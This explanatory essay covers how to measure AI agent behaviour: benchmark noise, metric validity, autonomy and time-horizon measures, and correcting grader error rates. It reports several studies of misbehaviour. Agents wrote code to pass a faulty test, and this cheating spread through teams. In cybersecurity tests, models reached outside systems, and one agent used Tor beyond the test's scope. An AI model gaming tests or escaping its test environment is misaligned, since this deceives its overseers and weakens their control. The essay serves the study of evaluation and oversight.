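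The written description may also be incomplete. The same post gives the example of cobblestones, which behave differently from smooth concrete. If a specification never mentions road surface, an hour on cobblestones would count as an hour inside the ODD.

### What carries over to a language-model agent

The refund agent can have a similar specification. The shop might require the current policy text in the prompt, the expected set of tools, and a conversation no longer than the longest one the shop has tested. Software can check all three at every model call. For this agent, counting conversations makes more sense than counting seconds.

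Suppose 1,200 conversations contain the old policy, 800 are too long, and 150 of these have both faults. Then 1,850 conversations, or 1.85 per cent, fall outside the specification. In the earlier month, the agent granted 40 of 2,000 forbidden requests. Suppose 60 of those requests arrived in conversations outside the specification and the agent granted 16 of them, a rate of 27 per cent. It granted 24 of the other 1,940, or 1.2 per cent. The shop should first fix its policy delivery and its handling of long conversations, but even with both fixed, the agent would still miss the target of fewer than 1 in 100.

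Vehicle engineers also predict how likely a vehicle is to leave its operational design domain (ODD). *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* proposes a standard warning when that probability passes one threshold and a critical warning when it passes a higher one. The refund agent's harness could similarly hand a conversation to a member of staff as it nears the maximum length tested.

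The analogy is weaker for the content of conversations. The shop can list the permitted tools, but not every reason a customer might give for a late refund. This difficulty affects machine learning in general. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions, and a model can learn from examples instead.

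The system may handle even a listed condition badly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the ODD from the system's learned model of it, which is approximate and may have gaps where training data were missing or wrong. If the shop declares that the agent serves customers in Welsh but has tested it on three Welsh conversations, a Welsh message is within the specification, but the shop still knows little about how the agent will respond. The shop should record each condition with the number of test cases it had.

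Agents can also change their own environment, for example by installing software or writing files that they read later. A list of tools and permissions recorded at the start of a task may be wrong by the end, so measurements need to be repeated during long tasks.

### How computing resources shift test scores

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) shows that memory and processor time affect measures of ability. The company's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, and noticed that their scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6 per cent of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

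The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Each task runs in a container, an isolated software environment with its own share of the machine. A container has a guaranteed allocation and a hard limit, and the system kills any container that exceeds its limit. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory could end a task. The leaderboard's provider declared the same resources but tolerated temporary excesses.

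Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap.

| Resource setting | Tasks with infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| Uncapped | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

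Raising the resource cap from 1x to 3x reduced errors by 3.7 points with no clear gain in success, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap reduced errors by only 1.6 points more, but success rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from approaches that only work with ample resources, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

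One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some agents begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The memory limit therefore partly determines which ability the test measures, since a tight limit favours agents that use little memory and a loose one favours agents that make good use of heavy tools.

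The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents repair faults in existing software. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but did not rigorously test other companies' models. It recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and matched.

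Variation between runs makes small environmental effects hard to see. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on the benchmark SWE-Bench-Verified. The score from a single run of each task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even with the model's randomness setting at zero. The difference between two such scores would then have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), so a team that compares two memory limits with one run each could easily mistake chance for an effect of memory. Averaging five runs at each limit would cut that standard deviation to about 0.95 points.

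### When other agents are part of the environment

An agent's behaviour can depend even more strongly on what other agents have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. They could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code specifically to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

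Agents running on gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In the first round, while the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid traced most of this rise to a single sentence, which told the team agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents when it was removed. Anyone relying on a log that recorded "team" or "alone" but not the full instructions would have identified the wrong cause.

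When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them in the record (59 of 172) still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see six neighbours' code from the previous round, with no label showing whether it had passed. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest. Agents with a cheating neighbour may have differed in other ways, such as the round they were in, so this comparison alone does not prove that the neighbours caused the cheating. The experiments that gave agents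 the same cheat and changed only its label are better evidence of cause.

The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages do not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

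They do show that a cheating rate measured on agents working alone can greatly understate how often the same model cheats in a team. If several copies of the refund agent shared a file of notes, the shop would need to log which notes each copy had read before it paid a refund. It could then compare forbidden payments by copies that had read "Refunded after 40 days, no objection" with those by copies that had not.

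### A test that was not isolated

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examines four incidents from 2026 in which Claude models reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests meant to stay within a simulated network. All four prompts stated that the model had no internet access, and for months no one noticed that this was false. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

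The earliest incident dates from January. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the misconfiguration resulted from a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew of it until July. OpenAI (2026), another affected customer, reported that a misconfigured Irregular environment had also given its models internet access when their instructions said they had none.

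Looking for odd behaviour was a poor way to discover the open connection. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who read 1,000 complete transcripts would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no incidents (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an automated first stage passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review.

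A direct check would have been much simpler. Before the test, an engineer runs a script inside the environment that tries to contact a server the engineer controls on the open internet. It tries by name, by numerical address and through any proxy (a machine that passes on traffic for others). If the server records any contact, the environment is not isolated. The engineer should also run the script on a machine with known internet access, since a broken script would make every environment look isolated.

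The script has to run from every machine, and with every credential, that the agent could gain access to. In one of the incidents, the test container had direct internet access, so a single attempt from that container would have revealed the problem. In another, the model reached the internet with credentials it found inside the environment, so a check from the starting machine alone could have passed. Anthropic acknowledges in its July report that carefully validating all internet access paths beforehand would have helped expose the problem sooner.

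Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and to have the tested model try to escape first, under close supervision. It also asks them to write network limits in the prompt as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the environment is misconfigured, whereas a false claim gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic later found that the models' reasoning was also biased towards that conclusion, so the false claim only partly explains their behaviour.

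An environment can pass a connection check without being sealed, because the check covers only the paths its author thought of. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, which an ordinary connection check would probably have missed. Testers therefore also need to record outgoing connections during the run, from a point the agent cannot alter, and stop the run at the first connection not on the permitted list.

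### What hardware counters reveal

Processors, memory and network cards have activity counters that software can read every few seconds. These counters do not depend on the harness or on anything the model writes, but each measures something narrower than its name suggests.

Nvidia's standard tool reports utilisation as the share of time in which at least one program was running on the chip. A chip can therefore show 100 per cent while most of its circuits are idle. Power draw follows the amount of computation more closely, and multiplying it by time gives the energy used. If the refund agent's server draws 2.4 kilowatts and handles 1,200 conversations an hour, each conversation uses 2 watt-hours.

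The amount of memory a server is using limits what it can be running. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes, so a server using 40 gigabytes cannot be holding all of it in that form. High memory use is weaker evidence of what is running, since serving software often reserves most of the memory when it starts. Average memory use can also hide short spikes. A container with a 4-gigabyte limit might average 2 gigabytes over a minute and still be killed after half a second at 4.1. To detect the kind of failure Anthropic saw on Terminal-Bench, engineers need the peak reading and a count of killed containers.

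Network counters record the volume and timing of traffic, and connection records add its destinations. Combined with power and utilisation, these measurements can often be used to distinguish training a model from serving one. Machines that train a model together tend to exchange large amounts of data in regular bursts, while traffic to a customer-service agent rises and falls with the number of customers. An operator could try to hide the difference by adding artificial traffic or computation.

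These counters don't show what the work is for. A permitted £40 refund and a forbidden one require almost the same model calls, and so almost the same power, memory and traffic. In cybersecurity tests, even records of individual actions may not be enough to separate permitted actions from forbidden ones. Irregular explains that most monitoring tools also flag the attacks that the model has permission to carry out, so the monitoring has to take the scope of the exercise into account.

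Network data can show that an agent is behaving unusually, but not always why. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in which agents had internet access by design. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff could not tell from the alert why the agent was using Tor, so they reviewed its activity and found that it had gone beyond the scope of the test. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had begun three days before the alert, and the institute is now adding real-time monitoring of each evaluation.

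## Whether a metric measures the behaviour it is named after

A shop can record every conversation under known conditions, count without error and still give the result the wrong name. Suppose the refund agent closes 82,000 of a month's 100,000 conversations without passing the customer to staff. A manager who puts "resolution rate: 82%" on a dashboard is claiming that the agent solved the customer's problem in those conversations, but the shop has only counted how many ended without a handoff.

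Solving customers' problems is a construct, a property of interest that can't be measured directly. The share of conversations closed without escalation is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply these ideas from the social sciences to computing and argue that every proxy rests on assumptions about how it relates to the construct, which can do harm if they go untested. For example, some US health systems used predicted spending to decide which patients most needed extra care. Black patients had cost far less than white patients with comparable needs, and only 18 per cent of the patients that one model selected were Black.

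A metric is reliable if repeated measurements of something that hasn't changed give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, under a model that inferred teaching quality from pupils' test results. The shop can check its metric's reliability by comparing weekly results. With 25,000 conversations a week and a true rate of 82 per cent, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 0.24 points, so two weeks should rarely differ by more than about 0.7. A drop to 76 per cent would mean that the agent, the customers or the counting had changed. The count depends partly on when the weekly report runs. If it runs on Sunday night, a conversation that goes quiet on Sunday and reaches a member of staff on Monday counts as closed.

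### Testing one metric for the refund agent

Validity is how well a metric measures the construct it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. Two are face validity (whether the results look plausible) and hypothesis validity (whether they support interesting hypotheses about the construct). Each of the other five suggests a check on the metric "share of conversations closed without escalation", illustrated below with invented figures.

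Content validity depends on whether the metric covers the whole construct and nothing else. The agent has solved a problem if the customer gets the right outcome under the shop's policy. The metric also counts problems as solved when customers gave up or believed a wrong answer. It counts a conversation as a failure when the agent correctly hands over a £250 claim because it is over the agent's £200 limit.

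To check convergent validity, the shop compares the metric with a more trustworthy measure of the same construct. Staff could read 500 random conversations and judge whether the agent solved each problem. Suppose the metric gives 85 per cent for delivery questions and staff find 81 per cent solved, while the figures for damaged goods are 84 and 47 per cent. The metric is then roughly right for delivery questions but far too high for damaged goods. Comparing the metric with the share of conversations closed within an hour would help little, because both count customers who give up as successes.

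Discriminant validity concerns whether a metric is measuring something other than the behaviour it is named after. Suppose an AI agent escalates conversations to staff who work only during the day. At night, the agent closes 19,600 of 20,000 conversations without escalation (98 per cent), and by day it closes 62,400 of 80,000 (78 per cent). Unless night-time customers have much easier problems, most of that gap is due to the staff rota.

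A metric with predictive validity predicts related facts that are not part of its own calculation. Customers whose problems are solved should be less likely to write again about the same order. If a new version of the agent raised the metric from 82 to 86 per cent but the share of customers writing again within a week also rose, from 18 to 21 per cent, the prediction would have failed.

Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the metric. A manager who believes that the agent solves 82 per cent of problems might cut the support staff. Customers who had given up would then have even less chance of reaching a person. If customers with weak English give up sooner than others, they push the figure up and also suffer most of the harm. Rewarding a team for raising the figure would encourage it to make escalation harder, since that is the easiest way to raise it.

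The count is still useful for measuring how much work the agent passes to staff. To measure a resolution rate, the shop could count only conversations with no escalation, no repeat contact within a week and no breach of policy. It could then compare a sample of the results with staff judgements. If it replaced the staff readers with a language model, it would have to validate that model too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) examines the use of language models as judges, using Jacobs and Wallach's framework.

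### How long Claude Code works by itself

Autonomy is harder to measure than resolution because people disagree about what it is. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the word informally to mean how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. On this view, autonomy depends on the user and the product as well as the model, so testing the model alone cannot measure it.

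The February study measured how long the coding agent Claude Code works in each turn. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

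The finding that Claude Code "works autonomously for longer" is based on the 99.9th percentile of turn length, so it describes only the longest 0.1 per cent of turns. Anthropic considers these the most informative because they reflect the most ambitious uses. That is reasonable for studying where use is heading, but extreme percentiles are sensitive to who is in the data. By the time of publication the 99.9th percentile had fallen to about 42 minutes, and Anthropic suggests that one reason is that the number of users had doubled since January. Suppose 1,000 of a million turns last longer than 45 minutes, and new users then add another million short turns. The share of turns over 45 minutes drops from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, so the 99.9th percentile falls even though no existing user has changed their habits.

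Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster setting for one of its models produces output 2.5 times as quickly, which would cut a turn spent entirely on writing from 40 minutes to 16 without making the agent any less independent. On the other hand, the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. If better models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped at each release.

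The study also looked at how people supervise Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent. As measures of autonomy, these two trends conflict. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every action in advance and step in when something goes wrong. It also acknowledges that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the tool more from the start.

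Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) measures autonomy by who makes the decisions. A classifier attributed about 70 per cent of planning decisions (what to do) to people, but only 20 per cent of execution decisions (how to do it). Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions. This agreement between actions per prompt and the classifier's attributions is some evidence of convergent validity. Anthropic also checked its classifiers against telemetry, which showed code changes in more than 90 per cent of sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. That supports the labels for the type of work, but provides little evidence about whether the classifier correctly identified who made each decision.

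### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure that is easily confused with turn duration. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculated it from 228 software tasks. Engineers typically made about four timed attempts at each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 per cent of tasks it had no valid timings and used an expert's value. A program scored the models' attempts, and METR then fitted a curve relating success to the human time *t*:

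log odds of success = α − β log₂ *t*

If α is 3, β is 0.5 and *t* is in minutes, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success when log₂ *t* is 6, so its horizon is 64 minutes. It would succeed on 73 per cent of 16-minute tasks and 27 per cent of 256-minute ones. Its horizon at 80 per cent success would be about 9 minutes.

METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, far above Claude Code's 42-minute figure for turn duration. The two figures are compatible because the horizon measures how hard a task is. If a model takes 20 minutes over a task that would take a person five hours, the task counts as five hours for the horizon and 20 minutes for turn duration. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) stresses that the horizon is not how long an AI can work independently.

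The two measures can also change independently. Making a model faster shortens its turns but leaves its horizon the same. As users come to trust a model, they may allow longer turns even though the model hasn't changed. A more capable model has a longer horizon, but its turns will stay short if people give it small jobs or insist on approving every action.

Turn duration doesn't measure the quality of the work, so 45 minutes of unproductive work counts the same as 45 minutes of progress. METR's time horizon doesn't account for user interruptions or the consequences of mistakes. It also depends heavily on the kind of task, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Anthropic suggests that the two metrics together show users giving models less latitude than the models can handle. That may be true, but figures in different units cannot establish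 it, and a model that fails half its five-hour tasks may well need close supervision.

Estimates of individual models' horizons are not very reliable either. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, although the models had not changed. In March, METR reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

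The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. However, equal steps on METR's chart may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

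METR updated its time horizon measure on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. METR also added more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The original tasks all had answers that a program could check, so the original time horizon measured ability at checkable work.

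### One set of answers, three verdicts

Even when people agree on what to measure and which test to use, their conclusion can depend on how they summarise the results. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four similar prompts, and each model answered every prompt six times.

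The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model is right on a single try. They also estimated the chance that, in 16 answers across a family, four to each prompt, at least one is right, and the chance that all 16 are. Suppose a model answers three of a family's four prompts correctly six times out of six and the fourth five times out of six. Its single-try score is 23/24, or 96 per cent, and it is certain to be right at least once in 16. But if we draw four of the six answers to the fourth prompt, the chance that all four are correct is only 5/15, so the model's chance of getting all 16 right is 33 per cent.

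| Model | At least one of 16 right | Single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.7, 6.6 or 29.4 points, depending on which column is compared. The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try but averaged 86 per cent when all 16 answers had to be right.

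The single-try scores don't determine the last column. If Astra's mistakes were independent, a single-try score of 97.8 per cent would give it a 70 per cent chance of getting all 16 answers right (0.978 to the power of 16). It did much better than that because most of its mistakes fell on a few prompts that it got wrong nearly every time. Another model with the same average could spread its mistakes over many prompts and be far less consistent.

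These scores do not estimate error rates in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model on a test panel had got wrong. They also counted refusals as failures. If they had not, Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4 per cent for consistency instead of 63.0. People gave correct answers 90.8 per cent of the time on the original question in each family, but each person answered only once, so there is no human figure for consistency.

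The right summary for the refund agent depends on whether customers can retry. If each customer asks once, the average is enough to predict how many forbidden refunds the shop will pay. If customers can rephrase a forbidden request and try again, the shop needs to know how often the agent refuses every attempt. If attempts were independent, an agent that grants 2 per cent of forbidden requests would give at least one forbidden refund to 7.8 per cent of customers who tried four times.

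### Does AI need its own theory of measurement?

Disagreements like these lead some researchers to argue that the whole field lacks foundations. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) starts from the premise that AI systems have many attributes, such as capability, fairness and interpretability, which overlap or lack clear definitions. Nobody has a rule for combining abilities that is equivalent to adding lengths. In Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was consistently right on 46.5 per cent of mathematical and algorithmic families, compared with 30.0 per cent for GPT-6 Luna. On reasoning and language, Flash-Lite scored 17.2 per cent and Luna 52.2 per cent. Any overall ranking of the two therefore depends on how much weight each subject gets.

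Perrier's next premise is that AI systems change as developers train and update them, so a changed result could come from an unreliable metric or a change in the system. This is a difficulty over months, but for a short test the shop can fix the model version and the harness. Perrier adds that people can observe most of the important properties only indirectly, through benchmarks, logs or surveys. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and personality, and Jacobs and Wallach's checks are one way to deal with it.

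The argument also relies on the fact that results depend on context, as the experiments with memory limits and cheating teammates showed. This is a reason to state the conditions of a measurement, but it does not by itself call for a new theory. Engineers, for example, quote the length of a steel part at 20°C because steel expands as it warms.

How people measure something limits what they can conclude from the measurement. Tools from reliability engineering and risk analysis need numbers on a known type of scale, which many AI metrics do not provide. In Anthropic's February study, a model rated the autonomy of individual tool calls from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Nothing ensures that the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 7 to 8, and Anthropic treats the scores only as comparative indicators.

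Perrier concludes that today's metrics work within narrow domains but do not allow sound comparisons across domains. As a remedy, the paper outlines a formal theory that would specify when numbers can represent a relation such as "at least as capable as". The theory would draw on metrology (the science of units and calibration), psychometrics and the mathematics behind statistics. The paper argues convincingly that measuring AI is difficult, but other sciences handle most of the problems it describes with existing methods. Perrier anticipates this objection and replies that a shared theory would help researchers replicate results and regulators compare products. Common definitions might achieve much of that without a general theory.

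An engineer could also reply that a metric only has to improve decisions, which people can check against outcomes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems from the Point of View of AI Ethics* (Kemell, Nurminen and Vakkuri, 2024) cites an account of monitoring as spotting an abnormal value, looking for possible causes and correcting them. If the share of a shop's conversations closed without escalation falls from 82 to 70 per cent in a day, the shop can discover that its refund tool is down without first deciding what "resolution" means.

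The same approach works for larger choices. The shop could send half its customers to a new version of the agent and compare the two versions on repeat contacts, complaints and the payment ledger. In the earlier example, the new version had a higher closure rate, but more of its customers wrote back. The shop would keep the old version, and would know that a higher closure rate can accompany worse outcomes. If the version with the higher closure rate also had the better outcomes in 17 of 20 such trials, the shop would know roughly how far to trust the metric.

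This reply is persuasive when outcomes arrive quickly and mistakes are easy to reverse, but often at least one of these conditions fails. In its June study, Anthropic could not observe whether people went on to use the code Claude had written. Repeat contact is itself a proxy, since an unhappy customer may go to another shop. Before raising the agent's limit from £200 to £5,000, the shop would need good evidence that its tests measure resistance to fraud, because the first bad outcome could be very expensive.

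## Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

Payment ledgers and error codes don't record some behaviour, such as the shop's refund agent telling a customer something false about the refund policy, as Air Canada's chatbot did. To measure how often this happens, the conversations have to be read. At two minutes each, a person would need more than 3,300 hours to read a month's 100,000 conversations, so the shop uses a grader to label them instead. But when a behaviour is rare, the share of records a grader flags can be several times the true rate.

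### The criterion and the human labels

The shop first has to write down what counts as the behaviour. "The agent misstates the policy" doesn't specify whether to count an old deadline the agent quoted because the harness supplied the old text, or a wrong answer it corrected two messages later. Unless the shop settles such cases, how they are counted will depend on the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card (a safety report released with a model) reports that when OpenAI looked into one of its scores for hateful content, it found that the failures came from requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

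Two members of staff then label the same conversations without seeing each other's answers. Suppose each marks 20 of 1,000 conversations as containing a misstatement, and 8 of these are the same. They gave the same label to 976 conversations, or 97.6 per cent, but two people who each marked 2 per cent at random would be expected to agree on 96.08 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (97.6 − 96.08) / (100 − 96.08), or about 0.39. The two readers need a clearer criterion before their labels can be used to test a grader.

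Experts disagree too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations were desirable. A grader's measured accuracy therefore depends on whose labels the company takes as correct.

Once the labels are good enough, the shop runs the grader on conversations that people have labelled and counts the four possible outcomes in a table called a confusion matrix.

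| | Grader flags it | Grader does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found a misstatement | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| People found none | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The grader flags 180 of the 200 true cases, so its sensitivity is 90 per cent. It leaves 990 of the 1,000 non-cases unflagged, so its specificity is 99 per cent and its false-alarm rate is 1 per cent.

### Correcting the flagged share

Now suppose the grader flags 1,500 of the month's 100,000 conversations, or 1.5 per cent. Call this flagged share *q* and the unknown true rate *p*. Flags come from true cases the grader catches and from non-cases it flags by mistake:

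q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the refund agent, it gives (0.015 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.89, or about 0.56 per cent, which is roughly 562 conversations. The grader catches 506 of them, misses 56 and flags another 994 that contain no misstatement, so only about a third of its flags are correct.

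The estimate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 98.5 per cent instead of 99, false alarms alone would produce a flagged share of 1.5 per cent, and the estimated rate would be zero. At 99.5 per cent, the estimate would double to 1.12 per cent. Sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering it from 90 to 80 per cent raises the estimate only to 0.63 per cent.

The shop doesn't know the specificity that precisely. Ten false alarms in 1,000 non-cases are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, and so with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 1.1 per cent. To pin down a 1 per cent false-alarm rate to within 0.1 points, with 95 per cent confidence, the shop would need this many labelled non-cases:

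n = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001² ≈ 38,000

Even then, the estimated rate would run from 0.45 to 0.67 per cent.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same correction to language models that judge other models' answers. They show that the raw flagged share is too high when the true rate is below a threshold and too low when it is above. The threshold is the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates. For the refund grader that is 1 / (1 + 10), or 9.1 per cent, so its raw flagged share will overstate how often any behaviour rarer than that occurs.

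Lee and colleagues also simulated a judge with 90 per cent sensitivity and 70 per cent specificity, using 1,000 answers for it to grade and 200 human-labelled answers for calibration. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracy levels. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval around the raw score hardly ever contained the true accuracy, except at a few levels where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. An interval that used the correction and allowed for uncertainty in both sets of answers contained the true accuracy about 95 per cent of the time.

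They then tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The researchers treated the votes as correct, had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs, and used a tenth of the votes as calibration labels. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models, and the intervals contained the true rate 95 to 99 per cent of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

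### Using a small number of human labels well

Since the correction needs human labels anyway, a team may do better to estimate the rate from those labels alone, without the AI judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when this is true. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 85 per cent before the corrected estimate can beat one based only on the same number of human labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges.

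Prediction-powered inference combines human and grader labels without estimating the grader's sensitivity or specificity. Suppose the grader flags 1.5 per cent of a stream of conversations, and staff label a much smaller random sample of 10,000. In that sample, staff find 60 misstatements (0.60 per cent) and the grader flags 160 (1.60 per cent). The grader overcounts by 1.00 percentage point in the sample, so the shop subtracts 1.00 from 1.50 and estimates a rate of 0.50 per cent for the whole stream.

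A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human figure and adjusts it:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged share in the stream − flagged share in the sample)

The number λ depends on how well the grader's labels predict the human ones. For the refund grader the best value is about 0.34, which gives an estimate of 0.60 + 0.34 × (1.50 − 1.60), or 0.57 per cent. This is below the human rate of 0.60 per cent because the grader flagged a slightly larger share of the sample than of the stream. If the grader's labels were useless, λ would be near zero and the estimate would stay close to the human rate.

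In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the variance of each method and prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when both use a random labelled sample. The table applies their formulas to the refund agent, with a true rate of 0.56 per cent, 10,000 human labels and a stream so large that its flagged share is known exactly.

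| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±0.22 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.20 points |
| Human labels alone | ±0.15 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.12 points |

Two of the three methods that use the grader do worse than ignoring it. The behaviour is so rare that the grader makes almost twice as many mistakes as there are real cases of the behaviour, and those mistakes add noise. PPI++ does better because it gives the grader less weight, and its estimate is as precise as one from about 14,300 human labels alone. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question. For a single metric, a team can at least calculate what it would gain from each option.

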